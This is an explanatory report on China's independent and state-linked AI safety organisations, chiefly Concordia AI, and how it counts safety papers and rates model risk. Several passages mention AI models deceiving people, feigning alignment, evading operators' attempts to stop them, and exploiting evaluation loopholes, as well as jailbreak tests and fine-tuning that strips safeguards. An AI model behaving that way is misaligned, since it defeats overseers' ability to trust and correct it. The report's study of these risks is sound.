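# Independent AI safety organisations and grassroots communities in China

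## Which AI safety groups in China are independent, and independent of what?

A small number of organisations, student clubs, translators and online communities in mainland China work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. No government body, state university or company founded, staffs or directs them. The best known is Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise (an organisation with a public purpose that usually registers as a company and earns income), which publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast interview with two of its leaders, introduced it as "an independent Beijing-based organization". That description is fair if it means independent of any particular government body, university or company. But every organisation in China operates under the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the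 government it directs), so a group's independence also depends on how much of its conduct it decides for itself and how much the party-state decides.

These groups work on frontier AI safety, which concerns severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One is catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping a person with little training to make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. Another is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and gets around their attempts to stop it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judged the evidence for such risks inconclusive but growing. By then, developers had documented models that deceived people to reach a goal or feigned agreement with human values. Chinese regulators have instead focused mostly on whether chatbots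 produce text that the party forbids.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (guarding against attackers and threats to the state). When a new version of Chinese companies' pledges on AI *anquan* came out in July 2025, its official English title used both words, "security and safety", as Wang Miao (汪淼, 2025) reported for the news site IT Home.

A Chinese official who praises AI safety may therefore have any of several things in mind. Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 included the phrase "loss of control". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of comments on the speech, wrote that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. The same contributor warned that another term in the speech might refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology,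 and thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned systems in the way that foreign researchers do. In day-to-day regulation, the authorities still concentrate on content rules, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from Human Rights in China, an advocacy group critical of Beijing, cited research that found political requirements built into the technical standards for generative AI. A Chinese body that "does AI safety" may spend much of its time on censorship, so a count of such bodies is of little use without checking what they test.

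### Who does the work

Most AI safety work in China happens inside the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are government-backed research institutions, and TC260 is a committee of the national standards body. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) put these four and a policy institute at Tsinghua University at the top of their list of Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes. Several countries have set up these government-backed institutes to study and reduce AI risks.

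None of them exists mainly for safety. According to a 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, the Beijing academy trains its own models, so safety has to compete for resources. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest. It has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also develops models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, so he runs a model developer while leading the drafting of safety standards for its industry. China has few outside watchdogs to question this arrangement.

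The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is linked to the state but is not quite a government office. Eight institutions launched it in February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. According to Singer and colleagues, well-connected scholars pushed for the association and the government supported it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the state planning agency later confirmed this support in public. In mid-2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. If independence means freedom from state direction, CnAISDA is not independent, because every founding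 member is a state institution or has state backing, although ChinaTalk's writer discusses it among China's independent safety organisations.

Universities produce the largest share of the research. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and reported on the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, found academics doing the work that non-profits do in the United States. He attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI, where speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as their models. Labenz withheld the names of the people he met, so readers can't check his private conversations, but the institutions are easy to identify. A state institute leads the Beijing Key Laboratory for AI Safety and Superalignment (superalignment is the problem of keeping systems more capable than people in line with human intentions),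 with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Professors have more freedom than ministry researchers to choose unusual questions, but Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and research priorities tend to follow national ones.

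Companies also do safety work, but accounts differ on how seriously they take it. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Executives at one large technology company told Labenz forcefully that they care about catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. Asia Society, drawing on conversations with many people at the Shanghai conference, concluded that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and give it little priority as research. Asia Society's account seems more reliable, since executives have good reason to impress a foreign visitor, though the two can both be true of different firms. A newer kind of business sells safety services. The state-run Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* quotes the chief scientist of one, Fangcun AI, which it describes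 as a third-party AI safety company. Such a firm may be independent of government ministries but still depend on the developers whose models it checks.

Outside these institutions, little remains beyond Concordia AI, some student and reading groups, and people who translate or write in their spare time. ChinaTalk's writer, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who would have liked to work on AI safety full time, but found hardly any jobs for them. The essay concludes that worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but in China "it's more of a hobby." Labenz, who came to a similar view, reports that Chinese citizens can set up non-profits, but the authorities expect them to provide services with an obvious social use, and a speculative research agenda does not look like one.

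### Five points on which independence varies

Independence is a matter of degree, so a single label leaves out most of what readers want to know about a group. A fuller description covers who founded the group, who funds it, who can close it, who appoints its leaders, and what it can publish.

Who founded a group is the easiest fact to establish but probably the weakest evidence of whether it is independent. Officials can take over a private initiative, and scholars can get official approval for a project of their own, as the people behind CnAISDA did. Funding and appointments are better evidence because they constrain a group year after year.

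China's Charity Law of 2016 places all charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and no group, whatever its legal form, can expect to survive a firm decision by the authorities to close it. Groups differ in how much effort it takes to close them. A ministry can presumably dissolve its own think tank by internal order, while officials who want to shut a private organisation must at least find grounds.

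Independent groups and state-affiliated bodies can evidently both publish unfavourable findings about AI models. Concordia AI runs a website in Chinese and English that compares 47 frontier models on capability and safety. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese models come out well behind the best American ones, and that Concordia publishes this "without apparent difficulty". Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an evaluation by a state-affiliated think tank, which found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Open criticism of government policy would be a harder test of the freedom to publish, and Labenz thinks political activism is out of the question for Chinese non-profits. Academics are cautious too. A professor told him that colleagues avoid *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario in which the United States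 and China race to build superhuman AI, as "too political".

A government-organised NGO (GONGO) looks like an association or charity, but officials set it up or run it. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued the companies' commitments of December 2024, is a consortium under the guidance of the industry ministry. CAICT serves as its secretariat, and according to Wang, Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance. The GONGO label fits a little loosely because the alliance is a trade body, but its pattern of control is typical of GONGOs.

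| | CAICT (state-backed institute) | AIIA (government-organised NGO) | Concordia AI (social enterprise) | Campus club (student group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded it? | The state | An industry consortium, with ministry guidance | Brian Tse, its chief executive | Students |
| Who pays? | The state, with income from services | Unclear; CAICT provides the secretariat | Hard to tell from outside | Mostly members, with their own time |
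| Who can close it? | The ministry | In practice, the ministry | Government regulators | The university |
| Who appoints its leaders? | The ministry | CAICT's president is secretary-general | The organisation itself | Members, if the university agrees |
| What can it publish? | Tests and policy papers in line with official aims | Company pledges and industry guidance | Model ratings and reports, short of political criticism | Posts and reading lists, within university and platform rules |

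These entries are not equally certain. CAICT is part of a ministry, which determines nearly all of its column. The student column describes a typical campus club and is inferred from how Chinese universities work, where the person at the top usually answers to the party. A club that meets off campus or online would look different. Concordia AI's doubtful entry is money. A ChinaTalk article describes the country's independent safety organisations as "thinly staffed or financially opaque". A group with opaque finances can still be independent, but outsiders have to take that partly on trust.

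Concordia AI also works closely with state researchers. In July 2025 it and Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published a framework for managing frontier AI risks and an analysis of the risks that Chinese and foreign models pose, according to AI Frontiers. Working with a state laboratory does not make Concordia answerable to it, but the partnership gives Concordia some reason to be careful about what it says, and the table does not cover that kind of pressure. Abroad, Concordia appears under its own name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors, alongside people from universities, think tanks and research groups in several countries.

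### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

A Chinese group that is independent of the party-state may still have drawn on movements abroad, and two of these recur in the history of AI safety. Effective altruism uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its followers reasoned that preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would outweigh almost any other good deed, even if the catastrophe were unlikely, and the movement became an early source of money and recruits for AI safety. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers around LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning, where many arguments about AI risk first took shape. Members of both were willing to follow an argument to a conclusion that most scientists then thought absurd, and a few wealthy patrons were willing to pay them to do it. Labenz credits the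 whole American field to that combination, which has no equivalent in China. He asked a Chinese professor who had published many safety papers whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)" (a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster) over lunch, and the professor wondered whether Americans really did that. One conversation is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of what Labenz saw, which was people who had come to the subject through ordinary academic careers. The few Chinese groups that did draw on these movements gained ideas and contacts that no ministry had supplied, but the connection can make them look foreign at home.

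### The groups by date

- **October 2023:** Concordia AI publishes its first *State of AI Safety in China* report, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit.
- **October 2023:** Chinese and Western scientists hold the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, in Oxford. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* counts five by 2026.
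- **December 2024:** The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issues safety commitments with 17 companies behind them.
- **February 2025:** CnAISDA makes its public debut in Paris.
- **By June 2025:** Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works much like a safety institute for the city.
- **July 2026:** Tsinghua's College of AI opens its safety hub, and Concordia AI issues the 2026 edition of its report.
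- **No single founding date:** effective altruist, rationalist and student groups, which are loose circles on campuses and online.

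## What is Concordia AI, and what does it do?

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI (安远AI) and still runs it. The organisation advises Chinese companies and officials on AI safety, trains researchers, and explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners, mostly in English. In Britain or the United States, several organisations would divide this work.

### Founder and origins

Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2025). In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he said he had started in the field about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and in deep learning hardware. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, got him thinking about how societies should govern such systems. He went to Britain, became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the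 Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and studied how governments had handled earlier dual-use technologies. Around 2019 he gave OpenAI outside advice on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He also wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*.

He then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia at about that time. He did not give a year, but the order of events suggests 2019 or soon after. GovAI's website still lists him as head of "Concordia Consulting", presumably the organisation's earlier name. It was called Concordia AI by October 2023, when the first *State of AI Safety in China* report came out.

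Kwan Yee Ng, the other person foreigners are likely to meet, has a background in international relations and studied at the London School of Economics and Peking University. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and then worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a well-known scholar of China's relations with the United States. At Concordia she has managed its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track II dialogues (unofficial meetings of experts from different countries). She also joined the writing team for the first international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

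Both therefore knew the Western institutions where much of the thinking about extreme AI risk developed, and had worked in leading Beijing institutions. Few people had this combination of experience by 2020, which probably explains much of Concordia's later position.

### Legal status and income

Concordia gives its fullest public account of itself at the end of the spring 2024 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China*. It calls itself a "certified social enterprise", and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance, but does not name the certifying body. Certification recognises an organisation's public purpose, and does not by itself show how it is registered with the authorities. Other descriptions vary. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, for example, calls Concordia a "startup".

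Concordia AI describes itself as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". It discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore as a possible conflict of interest, but says none of these payments were related to the report.

In that May 2024 disclosure, Concordia did not name the companies, give any amounts, or say whether it also receives grants or donations. Its sentence about government money describes its position at the time rather than a policy of refusing such money. It is also unclear whether "government" includes state-owned companies or state-backed laboratories. Concordia may have disclosed more since.

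The missing client names matter more now than in 2024, when Concordia mainly described what others were doing. It has since begun to rate models for safety, and it launched the second version of its rating platform on 19 July 2026, according to its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Anyone deciding how far to trust a rating would want to know whether the developer, or one of its rivals, pays Concordia for advice. There is no evidence that such payments have affected a rating.

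One job listing gives a rough idea of Concordia AI's costs. *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, posted on an effective altruism website, offered US$76,000 to $108,000 for a post in the Beijing office, with applications due by November 2025. An AI system wrote the listing's summary, so the figures may be wrong. If they are right, ten people at the bottom of that range would cost $760,000 a year before rent. Either consulting or a few generous donors could pay for that, and the 2024 disclosure does not show which.

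### Advice to companies and officials

Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia works directly with leading AI laboratories and companies, helping them write safety frameworks and adopt good practices. He gave the example of its July 2025 risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework's companion report covered more than 20 models and seven areas of risk.

The laboratory is state-backed, so the example reveals little about Concordia's commercial clients. Concordia's own research offers some indirect evidence about companies. In spring 2024 it looked at three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, that had recently published details of their safety measures. All had tried to make their models follow human intentions and avoid toxic content, but none had disclosed tests for frontier risks. Ng told Carnegie Council that spring that Chinese companies had been more passive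 about such risks than Western ones. Any advice Concordia had given by then had produced little that outsiders could see. Company practice has since changed. The newsletter's headlines for September and October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Because Concordia's clients are unnamed, it is hard to tell whether it had any part in either.

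Tse said that Concordia sits on national committees that set AI standards and gives expert advice to government bodies. By spring 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had made Concordia deputy chief expert of its committee on AI safety governance. Tse is an expert member of the alliance and an adviser to the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event notice from after July 2025. Concordia may well have used its committee seat to comment on drafts of the alliance's December 2024 company commitments, but it is unknown how much of the final text came from Concordia.

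These committee seats complicate Concordia's claim of independence but don't refute it. Concordia can truthfully deny that the government funds or owns it and still need officials' goodwill to keep its seats. The seats let it comment on rules before they are final, which outside critics in China could rarely do.

### Courses and fellowships

Concordia also tries to get more Chinese researchers to work on these problems. Around 2022 it ran a lecture series on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with Western speakers such as Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Max Tegmark. Its staff translated English papers to publicise the talks. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. It also organised what it describes as China's first fellowship programme in AI safety and alignment.

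The results of this work are the hardest to judge. Concordia's 2024 summary doesn't give the number of fellows or describe what they went on to do. By Concordia's count, Chinese papers on frontier safety rose from an average of about six a month between spring and autumn 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the following half year. But the release of ChatGPT and the British summit also came in the year before that increase, and most of the research groups are in universities that had their own reasons to take up the subject. The lectures and the fellowship probably account for only a small part of the increase.

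### Reports and briefings for foreign readers

Concordia is best known abroad for its writing in English. In the summer of 2023, when British officials and experts were debating whether to invite China to the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, Concordia argued publicly for inviting it. Tse told Carnegie Council that Chinese specialists followed the European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's safety research daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about comparable work in China. The first report was meant to reduce that gap. Tse's team expected it to be about 50 pages long, but it ended up at more than 150.

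Tse attended the summit and gave the report to other participants. China took part and signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm. Concordia was one of many voices in that debate, so the outcome doesn't show that it had any influence. The evidence that people read the report is stronger, since Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute, and Politico covered it.

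Before publishing the report, Concordia consulted experts and supporters in China to check that it was complete and "in line with their understanding", as Tse put it. This is good practice for a survey of other people's work, but it may also lead an author to soften a finding that would embarrass a colleague, and an outsider cannot tell how often that happens. Ng concluded from the report that China is more invested in reducing AI risks than many Westerners suppose, and that international coordination is therefore more feasible. The reports are best read as well-informed research by people who want that coordination to happen.

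Concordia AI publishes an English newsletter between reports. In spring 2024, Concordia said the newsletter came out every two weeks and had over 700 subscribers in AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media. Later issues include news summaries and *AI Safety in China* (2025), which reviews 2024 and gives projections for the year ahead. Concordia also hosts expert forums, including one at the World AI Conference in July 2024.

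### Singapore

Concordia now has a second office, in Singapore. In a job notice from after July 2024, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, it described a "growing presence" there and joint work with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes the testing of AI systems. The job required professional Mandarin and at least half the year in Singapore. In July 2025 Concordia published a *State of AI Safety in Singapore* report. At an event on its findings, Tse shared a panel with Vanessa Wilfred, an official who had helped to found Singapore's government AI safety institute. Jonathan Lee, who co-wrote and presented the report, had worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government.

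Singapore gives Concordia access to officials who deal with both China and the West, and a base outside mainland jurisdiction, whether or not Tse intended that. He has also been expanding its memberships. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* includes his statement on joining the organisation, an American non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, where he had once been a senior adviser.

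### How big is it?

The public pages do not give a headcount, but several signs suggest a small staff. Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote the spring 2024 report with help from colleagues, outside collaborators and reviewers. The newsletter fell behind in autumn 2024 because Concordia was busy with a study of how China tests AI for safety, according to *AI Safety in China #17*. It fell behind again in early 2025, which Concordia attributed to the Paris summit and other research. These delays suggest that the newsletter had no separate staff. By autumn 2026 it was coming out more often, with four numbered briefs in the seven weeks to 29 October, but it still relied on few people. Of the twelve posts published between 22 May and 29 October, Gabriel Wagner signed eight, five of them with Erik Lindblad, and the other four are unsigned.

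The Concordia staff whom foreigners can look up mostly work on policy and have degrees or experience abroad. This sample is probably skewed, because staff who write in English are the most visible. Concordia's staff also contributed to the technical analysis with Shanghai AI Laboratory and test models for the rating platform, so it must also employ or borrow people who can run such tests.

### Why so much depends on one organisation

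Labenz asked Tse which Western organisation was most like Concordia and suggested FAR AI, an American safety research group that also brings together experts from different countries. Tse saw much in common but no perfect match, because Concordia combines academic, industrial and policy work. It may do so partly because the field has so little paid work that a group relying on one activity might not survive. Consulting fees, for example, can help fund a newsletter. The activities also help each other. Staff learn from committee work what officials are thinking, which makes the English briefs worth reading, and a foreign readership makes Concordia more useful to Chinese institutions that want to be heard abroad.

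Concordia also started early. Few foreigners wanted an English guide to Chinese AI safety before ChatGPT, and when demand suddenly grew in 2023, Concordia already had the contacts and staff to write one. Since then, a newcomer would have had to persuade officials, companies and foreign institutes to deal with a second group when they already knew the first. Chinese politics probably strengthens this common first-mover advantage, since an official takes less risk with a partner whom other officials have already accepted.

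If Concordia closed, most Chinese safety research would continue. Concordia's 2025 count included about 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety, and they do not rely on Concordia for their salaries. State bodies would keep testing models. Chinese students would lose one of the few places where they could do this work full time outside a university, a company or the state, and the public would lose a set of safety ratings from an organisation that does not build models or answer to a ministry. Foreign governments and researchers would probably notice first. Newsletters such as ChinaTalk and Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI would still cover the subject, but their writers do not sit on the alliance's safety committee. The Singapore office could perhaps keep publishing the English briefs for a while, but it would know less about what was happening in Beijing.

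## How does Concordia AI measure AI safety in China, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Concordia AI publishes two sets of numbers. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports count Chinese research papers on frontier AI safety and the groups that write them. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores Chinese and foreign AI models on their dangerous abilities and on how well their safeguards work. The paper count is decent evidence that Chinese researchers are paying more attention to the subject, but it is weak evidence of how safe Chinese AI is. The model scores measure safety more directly, but they are harder to get right, and Concordia works with some of the developers that a platform like this would rate.

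### What the reports cover

Concordia published the second edition, a set of 107 slides, on 14 May 2024. It mostly covers what had changed since the long survey of October 2023. Its topics are technical research, Chinese and international governance, company practice, and the views of experts and the public. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the security side of *anquan*, where much official work falls.

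Concordia found new Chinese work that year on "unlearning" (making a model forget dangerous knowledge), on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on tests for whether models seek power. It found much less on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI *anquan*, but these focused on content and data security. Concordia also counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with frontier safety.

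The policy chapters contain details that counts would miss. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng based on the 2024 edition, followed one set of risks through several official documents. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 advised developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception and self-replication. The first draft of a national standard, in May, left them out, and the committee then discussed such risks at length in a separate framework. Ng also noted that Chinese developers already have to do their own safety assessment when they register a model. If regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could add that subject to the form.

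Concordia published another edition in 2025 and released the 2026 edition on 14 July 2026, along with an interactive companion website, according to its newsletter. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the latest edition's main figures. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities.

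### How a paper gets into the count

According to the 2024 slides, Concordia began by collecting papers and preprints (papers posted online before formal review) from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It then kept only those about frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. This rule would exclude a paper on defending a small image classifier against tampering, even if the same defence might work on a larger system. Concordia acknowledges that the rule leaves out many papers relevant to safety, but accepted this to get a list it could be confident in.

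Concordia then sorted the remaining papers by subject, using categories adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. These include alignment and robustness (whether a system holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). Monitoring covers interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, while systemic safety covers wider problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and detecting deepfakes.

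Concordia makes all these decisions itself. It publishes the list of papers and a guide to its method, so readers can check any entry. Reasonable people would disagree about some entries. The 2024 survey includes papers on watermarking AI-written text, although unmarked text is far from catastrophic, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that checks, among other things, whether models respect "Chinese values, such as harmony". A reader who cares only about catastrophic misuse and loss of control would exclude both, while a Chinese official would probably want to add much more work on data security and content. Concordia's total depends heavily on its definition, which falls between these two.

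Concordia uses a second rule to count research groups. A group counts as "key" if at least one of its members is among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers. Those positions usually go to the senior researchers who guide a project. This rule was stricter than the one Concordia had used in 2023, so the number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 between the two editions, even though monthly output more than doubled. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four new ones. The group totals alone would therefore give the false impression that the field was shrinking.

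Concordia may have raised the bar again between 2025 and 2026, when the number of groups fell from about 31 to 28 while monthly output rose by more than half. Alternatively, a smaller set of groups may be writing more of the papers. Only the second explanation would suggest that interest in safety has become less widespread.

The count also depends on what "Chinese" means. The 11 groups of 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory of an American company, and a team from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose relevant research came from staff in the United States. Neither choice is unreasonable, but someone interested in work done in China would leave out the ByteDance team, and someone interested in Chinese institutions might leave out Microsoft Research Asia.

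### How much the growth in papers means

The rise from 36 papers to 57 is a comparison of two single months. If papers appeared independently, the typical chance difference between two such months would be about 10 papers (the square root of 93, the two months' total). The actual difference is 21, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But papers don't appear independently. Researchers hurry to finish before conference deadlines and then post their work at about the same time, so a growth rate based on single months is unreliable. The 2024 comparison was better in this respect because it used a six-month average and a seven-month one.

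The figures also don't include the total number of papers that Chinese AI researchers publish. AI research of every kind has grown quickly, so 57 papers could be a rising or a falling share of that total. The rise since 2023 is so steep that interest in AI safety has almost certainly grown in absolute terms, but the published figures don't show whether it has grown faster than interest in making models more capable.

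Concordia has tried to assess the quality of safety research as well as its quantity. In 2024 it found that eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. It took these credentials as a sign that the groups' safety work would be good, but admitted that they are "incomplete and lagging metrics". They mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects. A gifted researcher can also write a minor safety paper because the topic is fashionable, and it counts the same as a major one.

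The paper count is weakest as a measure of effort. Papers come mainly from universities, where promotion depends on publishing. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino describes technical research as still growing while independent groups have "basically no money". Both can be true because universities pay professors' salaries. The count also leaves out unpublished work, such as a year an engineer spends hardening a commercial model.

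The gap is clearest among companies. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The firm gave no comparable figure for American developers, and many of the 857 were presumably minor variants for which nobody would expect a safety report. Companies may also test in private. Even so, the growth in Chinese safety papers is a poor guide to how much developers disclose.

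### How the platform turns test scores into a risk index

Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. Its launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform monitors four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

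Concordia tests each model on a series of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with fixed scoring. Some measure dangerous abilities. For example, WMDP tests knowledge that would help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and CyBench sets hacking puzzles like those in student security competitions. Others measure safeguards. SOSBench contains harmful scientific requests that a model ought to refuse, and StrongReject tests 31 "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to drop its refusals. Concordia also uses MASK, a test of honesty, as an early warning of loss of control, reasoning that a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions.

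Concordia scores each model on capability and safety, and derives a risk index from the two scores. High capability with weak safeguards is the worst combination. Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, model B scores 75 and 50, and model C scores 55 and 60. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is both more capable and less safe than C. The most capable model is always on the frontier, however good its safeguards, so being on it does not by itself mean a model is unsafe.

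The launch summary doesn't include the formula for the index, and the same test results can produce an alarming increase or a modest one depending on how they are combined. Two hypothetical formulas, neither of them Concordia's, show the difference for a Model A that scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety and a successor that scores 85 and 70. If the index were capability multiplied by the share of safety that is missing, it would rise from 8 (80 × 0.10) to 25.5 (85 × 0.30), more than tripling. If the formula gave safeguards only half as much weight, the index would rise from 44 (80 × 0.55) to about 55 (85 × 0.65), an increase of a quarter.

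Concordia uses explicit thresholds in its related work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the ones that Concordia drew up with Shanghai AI Laboratory. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions, and a "red line" is an outcome that no developer should accept. Models fall into green, yellow and red zones, and developers should suspend or postpone the release of any model in the red zone. It is unclear whether the platform applies the same lines to its index.

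### What the platform has found

At launch, Concordia reported that the highest recorded risk index had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models outperformed human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

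Many models had poor safeguards. Only 15 per cent refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful biology requests in SOSBench, and 35 per cent refused fewer than a fifth. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk. Several Chinese families, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, had early spikes in risk and then improved, but the biological risk index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, another Chinese family. Among American models, Grok had a particularly sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. These results are for 2025 models, most of which have since been replaced.

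Concordia's next report, for the first quarter of 2026, was released on 29 May and found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is plausible, because developers can train a model fairly directly to refuse questions about nerve agents, but nobody has an equally direct method for making a model honest. If the loss-of-control finding still depends on tests such as MASK, though, it rests on weaker evidence than the misuse finding, because a model that tells the truth under questioning might still resist correction in situations the test doesn't cover.

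Version 2.0 of the platform followed in July 2026. According to the headline of Concordia's August update, risk indices had risen "severalfold" and multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The rises reported at launch were much smaller, at 17 to 50 per cent. The index can rise even while misuse safeguards improve, if capabilities grow faster. Part of the jump may also come from the new version itself, since new versions often change the tests or how their results are combined. The August figures are safest for comparing models with each other. Comparing them with the 2025 index requires evidence that Concordia scored both sets of models in the same way.

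### What the tests miss

Developers can train on benchmarks that anyone can download, by accident or on purpose, and a model may then do well on the test but badly on anything slightly different. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. Concordia accepts much of this, and in their framework Tse and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

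The framework also weakens Concordia's finding, reported at the platform's launch, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were generally about as safe as proprietary ones. Tse and colleagues explain that equal scores don't mean equal risk, because a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and the developer can't prevent this or withdraw the model once it is public. They therefore recommend testing open-weight models after trying to remove their safeguards, and treating them as dangerous at a lower level of capability. Most leading Chinese developers release open weights, so an index that scores models as released is likely to understate the risk from Chinese models in particular.

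Testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees with Concordia's account of rising capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that they first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. These results don't validate Concordia's index, because AISI doesn't use it.

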